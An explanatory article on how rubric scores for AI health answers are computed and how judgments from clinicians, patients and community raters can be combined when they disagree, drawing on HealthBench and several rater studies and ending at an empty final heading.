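# How to combine expert and lay judgments of AI responses when the raters disagree

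## How a rubric turns people's judgments into a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that raters use to score a piece of work. Teachers graded essays with rubrics long before computer scientists used them to score answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas note in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) that by early 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health. An open question about someone's health has no answer key, so scoring the answer requires judgment, and a rubric at least makes that judgment explicit.

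Whose judgment should count is much less settled. Clinicians are raters with professional medical training. Patients are raters who have the condition or care for someone who has it. Community raters are members of the public whom researchers recruit without requiring any training or illness, and "lay raters" covers both patients and community raters. Most studies have asked only one kind of person. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged health answers from language models. The judges were usually clinicians from a single specialty, in panels of five or fewer, and only public health studies used mixed panels. Different kinds of people often disagree about the same answer, so combining their judgments requires an aggregation rule, which turns many grades, ratings or rankings into one result. The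 simplest is pooling, which treats all raters as one group and counts each equally.

### From grades to a number

A criterion is a statement that a response either meets or does not meet, such as "The response says that antibiotics do not treat viral infections." A grade is one rater's verdict, met or not met, on one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question, from two coarser kinds. Holistic rubrics require a single overall verdict, and analytic rubrics score several qualities on a scale. The arithmetic below applies to atomic rubrics.

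Some criteria carry negative points. They describe things a good answer avoids, so a response that "meets" one loses points. The usual score is the sum of the points of all criteria met, penalties included, divided by the largest sum a response could earn:

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ max(wⱼ, 0)

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. Penalties can lower the numerator but are not included in the denominator.

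The documentation page Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, part of an open-source collection of tests for language models, gives a worked example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin. She fears needles and low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles and 4 for sending her to a professional about the dose. It subtracts 8 for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A response that meets all four positive criteria and incurs neither penalty scores 22/22, or 1. If it also invented clinical information, it would score 14/22, or 0.64. A response that met none of the positive criteria and incurred both penalties would score −10/22, or −0.45.

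Implementations differ on a minor detail, which is how they handle such negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure, which averages the scores of all conversations and then clips the mean to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode that Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues give in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's score separately before averaging. If two responses score −0.5 and 1, the official procedure gives 0.25 and the pseudocode gives 0.5, so a harmful answer lowers the overall score more under the official procedure.

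### HealthBench

The formula is best known from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics that Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Physicians wrote the rubrics. *TheraAgent* (2026) reports that there were 262 of them across 60 countries, with 49 languages and 26 kinds of medical training between them, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took 11 months. Language models generated most of the conversations. The users in them include both laypeople and professionals, but laypeople have no other role in the benchmark.

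Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, never zero. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used most of the benchmark to grade the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, and reports that about 30% of the criteria are penalties. A typical penalty takes 8 points from a response that recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Inspect Evals groups the criteria by what they test: 39% test completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% the quality of communication and 4% whether the response follows instructions. The communication criteria are the main test of whether a frightened person can understand the answer.

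Most criteria apply to a single conversation. The other 34, called consensus criteria, are general statements that recur across conversations, such as "this answer contains no factually incorrect information". At least one of them applies in 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) explain in *Position* that "consensus" means physicians agreed beforehand that the criterion was relevant to the conversation. There is no such agreement on whether a given response meets it.

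A language model, called an LLM judge, applies the rubric in place of a human rater. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which grades one criterion at a time. To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on the consensus criteria. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 and found the same pattern. The judge agreed with physicians at 0.707, and physicians agreed with each other at 0.681. These are macro-F1 scores, which weight "met" and "not met" equally and reach 1 when two sets of grades match exactly.

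That is reassuring evidence that the grades conform, but weak evidence that they are correct. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 all graded whether an answer was factually accurate, and found that all three agreed in 66.2% of them. If all three were right in those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in the rest, its accuracy would be 66.2% and the physicians' about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was right in every case, the physicians' accuracy would be 78.5%. The grades fit both possibilities because the data include no check independent of clinicians' opinion.

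In 2026 OpenAI followed with the smaller and narrower HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations, all started by medical professionals, and 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reproduces medical benchmarks and ranks models on them, reports that the score adjusts for response length and that the judge is the newer GPT-5.4. The project kept this version and dropped the original because eight current models' scores on the original had a standard deviation of at most 4 points out of 100. None of the five benchmarks it kept is mainly about helping patients and the public, so current practice has, if anything, moved away from lay users.

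### Where people can disagree

People can disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric, and the choice has large effects even when only physicians make it. In the test by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's summaries earned 38.2% of the available points on all criteria, and 84.2% on the consensus criteria alone (for those questions that had any). Specific criteria also revealed problems that general ones missed. About 93% of the summaries passed the general check for factual errors. Where physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to check for, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check. A response may lose no points for a danger that none of the rubric's writers thought of, which is a fair reason to want more than one kind of writer.

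*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. It instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid would object that guidelines simplify, go out of date and do not cover patients with unusual circumstances. They also found that clinicians already rely on guidelines when they write rubrics. About 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions in HealthBench Professional rest directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document, but in large studies of actual practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Clinicians may therefore want different criteria when grading responses than when treating patients. Neither the proposal to use guidelines nor the criticism of it gives patients a role in writing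 the rubric.

Rubric designers who agree on the criteria can still disagree about how many points each one should carry. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for failing a formatting criterion, so that a tidy but dangerous answer cannot score well. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers three sets of weights for one rubric. Safety counts for 5% of the total in the set for long-term patient records and 25% in the set for communication and safety, while communication ranges from 5% to 15% across the sets. Zheng and colleagues give every criterion the same weight, which is also a choice about how much each one matters, and they concede that this fails to capture how severe different clinical errors are.

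Finally, raters who accept both the list of criteria and the points can still disagree about whether a response meets a particular criterion. Physicians grading for HealthBench disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and usually only two of them graded a case, so a split left no majority. The judge in the insulin example counts the fear of needles as addressed because the response mentions fine needles and injection technique. A nurse might agree, while the woman who is afraid might think the response missed the point. Kaul and Khurshid strongly criticize using opinion in place of medical fact, but they accept that people have the final say on qualities such as empathy.

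An LLM judge gives one verdict on each case, but this disagreement remains, and the verdict depends on which model is the judge. When Inspect Evals re-ran the full benchmark with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, up from 0.16 in the original paper, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.32.

### What the score is for

How much these choices matter depends on how the scores are used. Ranking models only requires getting the order right, so a rule that lowers every model's score by the same amount does no harm. It also helps if the scores are spread out, and scores on the original HealthBench no longer are spread out enough. *InclusionMed* recommends using rankings to narrow down candidate models, and adds that a particular clinical deployment still needs validation in the setting where people will use the model.

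Rubric scores are harder to use for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision needs a level that counts as good enough. The usual formula lets points on one criterion make up for failure on another, and HealthBench sets no minimum. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, according to the original paper's figures as given by Inspect Evals, but this doesn't mean physicians are unfit to answer health questions. Zheng and colleagues also had physicians answer cases from the team's own benchmark, and the answers met an average of 10 of 30 criteria. They used that average as a threshold. A response that meets 9 criteria gets nothing, one that meets 10 gets 1/21, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. Across 11 models, this lowered the range of scores from 39.6–52.1% to 17.8–32.9%. They warn that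 the threshold is not a pass mark for clinical use. A stricter option is a gate, which is a criterion a response must meet before its other points count.

Developers also train models on rubric scores. *Health-SCORE* uses them as rewards, so the model learns to produce more of whatever earns points. A bad aggregation rule probably does the most damage in training. If it consistently rewards reassurance over accuracy, for example, the model will learn to reassure, even in conversations that no rater sees.

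### A toddler's fever

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a toddler's fever, and 15 people grade the response on a rubric with two criteria. Criterion A, worth 8 points, is "states correctly which signs need urgent care". Criterion B, worth 5, is "a worried parent can understand and act on it". The raters are three clinicians, three patients (here parents, as carers) and nine community raters. The case is invented, but the numbers are small enough to follow through any rule. These are the raters who find each criterion met:

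| Criterion | Clinicians | Patients | Community raters | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 points) | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 | 12 of 15 |
| B (5 points) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 15 |

Most clinicians think the response gets the urgent signs wrong, and almost everyone else thinks it gets them right. On whether a parent could use it, the clinicians are satisfied and most of the parents are not. Four aggregation rules, each of which somebody could defend, turn the same 30 grades into four different scores:

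| Aggregation rule | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 15 raters (pooling) | met | not met | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Majority of the clinicians alone | not met | met | 5/13 = 0.38 |
| Clinicians decide A, patients decide B | not met | not met | 0 |
| A majority in any one group is enough | met | met | 13/13 = 1 |

Pooled scores mostly reflect the community's view because nine of the 15 raters come from the community, so pooling is less neutral than it looks. The score also depends on the points. If they were swapped, so that B was worth 8 and A was worth 5, pooling would give 5/13 and the clinicians alone would give 8/13.

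If all 15 raters agree that a second response meets A and fails B, that response scores 8/13 under every rule in the table. The first response ties with it under pooling, scores lower if clinicians decide alone, scores lower still if clinicians and patients divide the criteria, and scores higher if any one group's majority is enough. If a developer made meeting A a requirement for release, the first response would pass under pooling and the any-group rule but fail under the other two.

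## Where clinicians, patients and the public disagree about AI answers

Real raters have split in much the same way as the imaginary ones in the fever example. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 263 questions from a Chinese question-and-answer book for people with Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis, the two main inflammatory bowel diseases. They put the questions to ChatGPT in September 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Three specialist doctors and three patients read each question with two unlabelled answers, one from the book and one from ChatGPT. They picked the answer they preferred and scored both from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, empathy and overall quality. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and every other system in this section, so the results show how raters differ but are a poor guide to how good AI answers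 are now.

The average accuracy scores from all six raters were nearly equal, at 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the doctors' answers (P = .63). But the doctors on the panel rated the doctors' answers as more accurate (P = .02), while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate (P < .001).

To see how the average hid this, call ChatGPT's lead d₁ among the doctors and d₂ among the patients. Each group supplied half of the ratings, so

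pooled lead = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

ChatGPT's pooled lead was 0.01, so its average leads with the doctors and the patients add up to about 0.02. One of these is negative, because the doctors rated ChatGPT lower and the patients rated it higher by a slightly larger amount. The test statistics suggest that each gap was only around a tenth of a point. If the doctors put ChatGPT 0.10 behind and the patients put it 0.12 ahead, a panel with three of each gives the reported tie. Recruiting a different mix of raters would change the winner even if each group's opinions stayed the same. Five doctors and one patient would put ChatGPT 0.06 behind, while one doctor and five patients would put it 0.08 ahead.

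The evidence for this split is weaker than it looks, especially on the doctors' side. Yan and colleagues corrected for running several tests, so they treated a P value of .03 on empathy as no difference. By the same standard, the doctors' P value of .02 on accuracy would probably not count as a difference either. The researchers suggest that patients lacked the knowledge to notice errors, but they did not independently check which answers were accurate. The three doctors also co-wrote the paper and were judging the work of fellow specialists. Two of the six raters said they had begun to recognise the two styles.

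Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete (P < .001 in each), and neither saw a difference in overall quality. Patients had helped write the book's answers to 20 questions, mostly on emotional matters, and those answers were rated better than ChatGPT's (P = .006).

### Errors that lay raters accept

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) argue that lay raters approve of answers that could hurt them, which would matter more than a difference of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to answer 150 questions from the telemedicine site HealthTap. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high-accuracy (56%) and low-accuracy (44%) groups. They then drew 30 answers from each group and added 30 that doctors had written on the site.

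The study had 300 community raters, but it divided them between three experiments. The ratings of unlabelled answers come from 96 people, who each judged ten answers while imagining that they had asked the question:

| Measure | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share answering yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
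| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

On the first three measures, the high-accuracy AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones did about as well as the doctors'. The raters' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

This is worrying, but some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer fell into that group if three of the four physicians answered "maybe" and the fourth answered "yes". The physicians also knew that they were judging AI. In a side experiment, six other physicians rated the AI answers and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness. Three of the original four, who did know, scored the AI answers lower on both. Some of the apparent gap between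 physicians and the public may therefore exist because the physicians knew the source and the public did not.

Raters do not always score AI answers lower when they know the source. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions* (2025) asked general users and therapists to evaluate answers from language models and licensed therapists. Participants who correctly identified the source still rated the models' answers higher for quality.

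A 2024 German study by Armbruster and colleagues provides better evidence that patients miss dangerous answers. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) summarise it in their review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Physicians and 64 patients rated answers from ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and from expert physicians to 100 real patient questions. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more correct overall (4.51 against 3.55 out of 5), but they marked a few as potentially harmful and scored those lower. The patients could not identify these answers and rated them highly. ChatGPT gave fewer harmful answers than the human experts did, so patients' failure to spot harmful answers is not specific to AI.

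Patients can also judge AI answers more harshly than clinicians do. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 records of text consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. In mid-2024 they had GPT-4 reply to the same patient messages. Three other oncologists rated both sets of replies for accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy, and 20 cancer patients rated them for trustworthiness, completeness and empathy. Some messages asked for an explanation of symptoms or test results (which the researchers called patient education), and the others asked for help with a treatment decision.

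For treatment decisions, the oncologists judged 98.0% of the doctors' replies and 96.9% of GPT-4's to be fully accurate. The patients found 93.3% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's. For patient education, they trusted the two about equally (77% and 78%), although the oncologists found errors in more of GPT-4's replies there (7.6%) than in its replies on treatment (3.1%). Patients' trust seems to have depended more on what was at stake in the question, or how personal the reply felt, than on the error rate.

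The counts in this study are more reliable than its significance tests. It reports no significant difference in accuracy for patient education (P = .39), but a standard chi-square test on those counts gives a P value below .001. The workload was also heavy, as two of the oncologists each had to rate more than 8,500 replies and each patient had to rate around 850 without pay.

### Who reports bias, and how many reports it takes

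In the studies so far, lay raters who disagreed with clinicians about errors usually noticed fewer of them, but lay raters report more problems with bias. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model that Google introduced in 2023. They asked 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 community raters whether its answers showed bias related to race, gender, income or other aspects of identity. All three groups used the same form, which defines several types of bias, such as stereotyped language or a failure to correct a prejudiced question. The groups shared a set of 240 questions, 100 of them written to provoke bad answers, and answers to 238 of the questions received ratings from all three groups. Usually three people from each group rated an answer.

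| | Physicians | Health equity experts | Community raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Share of answers that a majority rated as biased | 2% | 8% | 21% |

Community raters reported bias most often by either count. They may have noticed things the experts missed, since they came from a much wider range of backgrounds. Younger raters reported more bias than older ones, and Black raters more than White ones. Pfohl and colleagues also suggest that people without expertise may report bias as a precaution when they are unsure. The study cannot separate these explanations because there are no established correct answers about bias to check the ratings against.

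The gap between the two expert groups was less stable. Across the study's seven larger sets of adversarial questions, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%. Five of the nine equity experts had medical training, which may have narrowed the difference.

The size of a gap also depends on how many reports it takes for an answer to count as biased. Pfohl and colleagues compared physicians with equity experts on the answers that three members of each group had rated. Counting an answer as biased if any one rater reported bias widened the difference between the groups, and requiring a majority narrowed it. A simple model shows why. If each of three raters independently reports bias with probability p, then

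any one report: 1 − (1 − p)³
a majority: 3p² − 2p³

The physicians' rate of 8% and the equity experts' 22% are 14 points apart. If raters judged independently, the any-report rule would change these rates to 22% and 53%, a gap of 30 points, and majority vote would change them to 2% and 12%, a gap of 11 points (both gaps are calculated before rounding). Real raters do not judge independently, so these figures differ from the study's own results, but both move in the same direction.

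This pattern holds because both groups report bias fairly rarely. If one group reported it 40% of the time and another 60%, majority vote would widen the gap from 20 points to 30, and the any-report rule would shrink it to 15. In the Med-PaLM 2 data, majority vote narrows the gap between physicians and community raters from 35 points to 19, but widens it as a ratio, from about five and a half times as many reports to more than twelve times as many.

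The form's three options, "no bias", "minor bias" and "significant bias", can also make a majority hard to reach. If three raters each choose a different option, no option has a majority, even though two of the raters saw bias.

Majority vote can also discard a correct report. Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on nine questions about known racial misconceptions in medicine, with five physicians and five equity experts rating each answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert reported it. Most raters also missed the problem with answers that recommended race-adjusted kidney-function calculators, which newer calculators have replaced. The any-report rule would have caught the skin-thickness error in either group, but it also counts every mistaken or overcautious report.

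### Empathy has no reliable direction

It seems natural to leave empathy to patients, since they are the ones who should feel understood. The cancer-message study shows how much this could change a result. These are the shares of replies that each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy, the top two of five levels:

| Type of message and panel | Doctors' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
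| Patient education, rated by oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Patient education, rated by patients | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions, rated by oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Treatment decisions, rated by patients | 70% | 17% |

Oncologists rated GPT-4 above the doctors on both treatment decisions and education. Patients rated the doctors much higher on treatment decisions. Bai and colleagues say that patients also favoured the doctors on education, which is true of the top two levels but overstates a small difference. Patients' average scores for education were 3.70 for the doctors and 3.64 for GPT-4, and the medians were the same.

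The study's explanation is that GPT-4 added comfort, lifestyle advice and reminders about check-ups, which the oncologists took for empathy, while the patients struggled to find the information they needed. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. GPT-4 also saw only the messages, while many of the doctors already knew the patient's history. Without that history, a reply can fail to mention a patient's chemotherapy, for example, and feel cold even if it is kindly worded.

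Other studies do not repeat this reversal. In the German study, patients and physicians both found GPT-4's answers more empathetic than the experts' (the patients' average ratings were 4.18 and 2.70). The results are unclear in the bowel disease study, where Yan and colleagues write that patients found more emotional depth in the doctors' answers and that doctors saw no difference. The pooled average should then favour the doctors' answers, but it favours ChatGPT's, by 4.06 to 3.99.

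*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how experts and the public judge empathy, but in replies written by humans rather than AI. It uses 200 text conversations in which a person tried to help with a personal problem that the other party had described. In one of the four sets of conversations, the other party was not human. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers (members of the public paid for small online tasks) answered the same 21 questions, drawn from four existing or new rating schemes. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

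The experts considered a reply that began "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treated the problem as one everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the other person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations with a median expert rating of dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

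The experts' consistency with each other is poor evidence that they knew how the people receiving the support felt. The crowdworkers look careless by comparison, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that they may have given credit for good intentions or put in less effort. But the recipients had also rated the support in some of the conversations, and the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of the nine questions where a comparison was possible. Median agreement with the recipients was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recipients and crowdworkers may share a habit of giving polite, high scores, which would make them look more alike than they are.

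### Helpfulness, completeness and overall preference

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison of clinicians and parents. In July 2025, GPT-4o mini wrote summaries for families from the hospital notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Eight cardiologists and ten parents of heart patients took part, and two cardiologists and two parents read each summary. No parent saw a summary about their own child.

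Helpfulness was the only quality that both parents and cardiologists rated. On a scale from 1 to 4, the parents' averages on three questions ranged from 3.25 to 3.36, and the cardiologists' average on one question was 2.97 (P = .007). Parents rated how helpful the summary would be to them, while cardiologists guessed how helpful it would be to a family. The difference may therefore mean that doctors underestimate what families can use, rather than that the two groups disagree about quality. Other families might be less impressed, because some of these parents came from an advocacy group, and the parents were more comfortable with language models than the cardiologists were.

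The parents also found the summaries easy to read, rating them 3.36 on average, although a standard formula put the text between a tenth- and eleventh-grade reading level. The researchers had asked the model for a sixth- to eighth-grade level. We can't infer much from these ratings about how easy the summaries would be for parents who read less well.

The groups agreed about completeness in the bowel disease study but disagreed in the cancer study. The oncologists rated about 97% of both the doctors' and GPT-4's replies on treatment decisions fully complete. The patients rated 88% of the doctors' replies and 65% of GPT-4's at least moderately complete. But the oncologists looked for clinically important omissions, while the patients judged whether the reply dealt with all of their questions, so the disagreement may be about what "complete" means.

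*Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) has the same problem to a greater degree. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the same AI answers to 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, urgency and possible harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. This division of labour makes sense, but the ratings cannot show whether the groups disagree because each group scored different qualities. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) is better designed to detect disagreement. It tests whether 94 US adults and clinically trained raters recognise the same behaviours in AI emotional support, and treats how helpful the adults find a response as a separate question.

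Patients and clinicians can rank whole systems the same way even when members of each group disagree about most individual scores, provided that one system is clearly better than another. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026), patients and five physicians compared answers from several sources, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ordinary Google Search. Both groups most often ranked Gemini first and Google Search last. The physicians put Gemini first 63% of the time, but agreement between their individual ratings was very low, at 0.11 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

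### Which differences are consistent

The groups differ most predictably on medical error and harm, which lay raters are more likely to miss. The German patients missed harmful answers that physicians caught, and the community raters who read GPT-3's answers trusted doubtful ones about as much as they trusted doctors. The bowel disease study fits this pattern only if its doctors were right about accuracy. Lay raters do not approve of everything, as the cancer patients' distrust of GPT-4 shows, but their approval is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

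Physicians and community raters differed widely on bias, in a comparison that included 262 people but only one model and one set of questions. Some of the largest gaps were in ratings of empathy, and their direction changed with the setting. A correction that assumes lay raters are generous would suit the crowdworkers but be badly wrong for the cancer patients. There is too little evidence on helpfulness and completeness to support a general claim, partly because the groups often answered different questions.

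Most of these studies have many ratings from few people, which makes them look larger than they are. The bowel disease study's 1,578 choices came from six raters. Its statistical tests treat the questions as the sample, so they indicate whether these six people would judge similar questions in the same way, not whether other doctors or patients would. If how far patients favour ChatGPT varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the average of three patients has a standard error of at least 0.12 (0.2/√3), however many questions they answer. That is as large as the gap the study seems to have found.

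Few studies have both patients and clinicians judge the same AI content, as Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Knowledge and Care*, a study of diabetes advice. None of the studies described here had clinicians, patients and community raters all judge the same answers. It remains unknown how well community raters, who are the easiest to recruit, can stand in for people with the illness.

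## Finding out what kind of disagreement it is

In the fever example, one clinician thought the response stated correctly which signs need urgent care, and two thought it didn't. They may have disagreed for at least four reasons. A clinician may have made a mistake, such as skipping a line. The criterion may be unclear, because a response that lists three correct signs and omits a fourth could be judged correct or incorrect. The conversation may lack a fact that matters, such as how long the fever has lasted, and each clinician may have assumed a different answer. Or the clinicians may have different values, if one worries more about missing a rare emergency and another about sending healthy children to hospital.

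The right aggregation rule depends on why the raters disagree. A majority vote works well when the disagreement comes from scattered mistakes, because they tend to cancel out. If the criterion is unclear, the vote only counts how many raters read it each way, and if the raters' values differ, the result reflects the values of the larger group.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | What to do |
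|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's mistake | The same person grades the case again without seeing the first grade | The grade changes | Use more raters, or give accurate ones more weight |
| An unclear criterion | Some raters use the old wording and others a new one | Raters agree more under the new wording | Keep the clearer wording and regrade |
| Missing information | Some raters get the missing facts and others don't | Raters who have the facts agree more | Supply the facts, or grade how the response handles the gap |
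| A difference in values | Raters give their reasons | They accept the same facts and wording but weigh them differently | Decide whose values count, or report the split |

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which all raters give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the size of the panel. If raters grade independently and each finds 77% of criteria met, two of them will agree 65% of the time, and four will all agree only 35% of the time. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), four medical experts chose the better of two summaries or declared a tie. All four agreed on an average of 19.2% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but this is a far easier test when the experts are split, because more than one answer then counts as agreement.

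Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and p꜀ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall share of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, work through a real example in which two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding:

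| | Second examiner: yes | Second examiner: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| First examiner: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs, so pₒ is 0.883. By chance, both would say yes with probability (58/60) × (53/60) = 0.854, and both would say no with probability (2/60) × (7/60) = 0.004. That makes p꜀ 0.858, and

κ = (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.18

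Kappa is low despite 88% agreement because nearly every dog passed. Two examiners who passed almost every dog without looking would agree on 86% of them. Kowalska and colleagues then changed the table so that the examiners agreed on 27 passes and 26 failures, and kept the seven disagreements. Raw agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

The lower figure reflects real disagreement. Of the eight dogs that at least one examiner failed, both failed only one. Similarly, when few responses incur a rubric's penalty for dangerous advice, raters can agree on 95% of the grades and still almost never agree on which responses are dangerous. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each verdict separately, which for the dogs gives 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

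Physicians graded 77% of HealthBench's criteria as met, which is lopsided enough for the distortion of kappa to matter. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the distortion becomes evident at 60%, while in the dog simulations kappa was fairly stable up to 75%. At a 77% rate, chance agreement is 65%, so the physicians' 22.5% disagreement gives a kappa of about 0.36 if all criteria are pooled.

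Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between pairs of raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same grades were assigned to cases at random. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing grades, and when grades are on a scale, it can count a small difference as less disagreement than a large one. That suits a study in which clinicians, patients and community raters each grade a different subset of responses. For the dogs, alpha is 0.17, so it also has the problem with lopsided data. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that all kappa-like measures share this problem. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that scores from different measures are not always comparable.

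### Asking the same rater again

None of these measures can tell a careless rater from one with a firm and unusual opinion. Re-rating can, at least in part. Suppose two raters would grade a particular case as met with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that a second attempt is independent of the first. Then

disagreement between them − their average disagreement with themselves = (p₁ − p₂)²

If both have the same probability, the right-hand side is zero, and their inconsistency accounts for all the disagreement. Any amount above zero is a stable difference between them.

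Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, collected the data for a rough comparison of this kind. They hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had an answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1, and three of the six physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. At the end, every physician re-rated six answers from the start of the study. The right-hand column below converts the reported kappas back into percentages, on a three-point scale where this version of kappa (Randolph's) sets chance agreement at one third:

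| Quality of the whole answer | Same physician, twice | Two different physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 83% |
| Relevant | 86% | 81% |
| Communicates risks | 47% | 49% |

Physicians' correctness ratings were consistent with their own earlier ratings but less so with their colleagues', which suggests they held different opinions. On risks, they agreed with their own earlier rating no more often than with a colleague's, so they may have had no stable opinions to combine. Six answers per physician is a very small sample, and Bologna and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

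Experts in other fields change their minds too. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The researchers don't say how many scores this covers, and 37.5% could be as few as three scores out of eight.

A grade that stays the same on re-rating may still be wrong. The physicians who missed Med-PaLM 2's false claim about skin thickness might well miss it again, because some of them may believe it. Re-rating reveals slips, but outside evidence, such as a clinical study, is needed to detect a false belief that raters share.

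### Asking for reasons

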